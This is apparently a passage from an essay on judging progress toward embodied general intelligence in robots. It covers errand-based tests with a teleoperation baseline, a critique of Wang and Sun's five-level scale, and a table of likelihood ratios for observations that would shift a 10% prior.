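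Two changes would make a household-errand test for robots a better test of generality. First, the judge could choose the errand after the robot arrives, so that it might have to make coffee in one home and find out why the sink drains slowly in the next. Second, a person could try the same errand by operating the robot remotely, seeing only through its cameras. If the person succeeds where the robot failed, the hardware isn't to blame, but if the person fails too, we can infer almost nothing about the robot's intelligence from its failure.

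Wang and Sun (2025), in *Toward Embodied AGI*, offer a scale in place of a single test. They modeled it on the levels of driving automation:

- At level 1, a robot does one task reliably, such as grasping, even in unfamiliar surroundings.
- At level 2, it can break an instruction into steps, using a fixed collection of skills.
- At level 3, it handles very different kinds of task and adjusts to changes as they happen, but is unreliable when a task is entirely new.
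- At level 4, it copes with a broad range of new tasks.
- At level 5, it can meet almost any daily need and also understands itself and its social relationships in a humanlike way.

Wang and Sun judged in 2025 that robots stood between levels 1 and 2. Their example of level 1 was a model that could grasp objects in varied lighting and clutter but do nothing else. The scale usefully distinguishes new surroundings from new tasks. A robot that works in a hundred unfamiliar kitchens may still be at level 1, so a company can't reach level 3 just by getting its robot to work in more kitchens.

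The levels combine several abilities that need not improve together, though. Level 3 requires hearing as well as sight, and partly real-time reactions, so GPT-6 Astra's slow decisions would keep it below that level however many kinds of task it could manage. A robot that could cope with almost any new chore but had no sense of self would still be below level 5. Wang and Sun also set no pass marks, so someone has to decide how many kinds of task are enough for level 3, and a company with a large budget could train a robot separately on each of them. Only level 4 clearly rules out such training, provided that the tester keeps the new tasks secret.

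### Observations that would move the odds

Like the example of the imaginary driverless car, the table below uses the hypothesis that a system runs on a general learning method. "Acting first" is the view that skill at sensing and acting is the way to general intelligence, and "general first" is the view that general ability comes before perception. The ratios are rough judgments, and each row starts again from 10%. The observations overlap, so multiplying the ratios would exaggerate the result.

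A skill learned in minutes is strong evidence of general progress only if the system's training included nothing similar. Suppose that, under this condition, a general system would learn the skill 40% of the time and a narrow one 5% of the time. Success would then be 8 times as likely from a general system as from a narrow one. If nobody outside the company can inspect the training data, that ratio might be only 2, because a narrow system could have trained on something similar.

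Sensory training that improves unrelated reasoning would be the most surprising result, because only the acting-first view gives a reason to expect it. The improvement would have to be larger than that from an equal amount of other training and appear in reasoning unrelated to space or movement. A general method might show it 30% of the time and a narrow one 3%, a likelihood ratio of 10. Not finding it would be much less informative, with a ratio of about 0.72, because even a general method would usually not show it. The evidence so far points the other way, since SIMA 2 became somewhat worse at mathematics and programming when it learned to play games.

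| Observation | View that predicts it | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more task mastered after weeks of practice at it | All three | 1.1 | about 11% |
| Near-perfect play in secret games of a well-known kind | General first | 2 | about 18% |
| A model with no robot training controls an unfamiliar robot | General first | 4 | about 31% |
| Success in 20 unprepared homes at errands chosen on the day | Acting first; general first, once robot hands are good enough | 5 | about 36% |
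| A new kind of skill learned in minutes, with nothing similar in training | Acting first and general first | 8 | about 47% |
| Sensory training that improves unrelated reasoning | Acting first | 10 | about 53% |
| Failure at a chore that a person can do by operating the same robot | Narrow skill; general first, for the time being | 0.6 | about 6% |
| Failure at a familiar task after a small change of layout | Narrow skill | 0.3 | about 3% |
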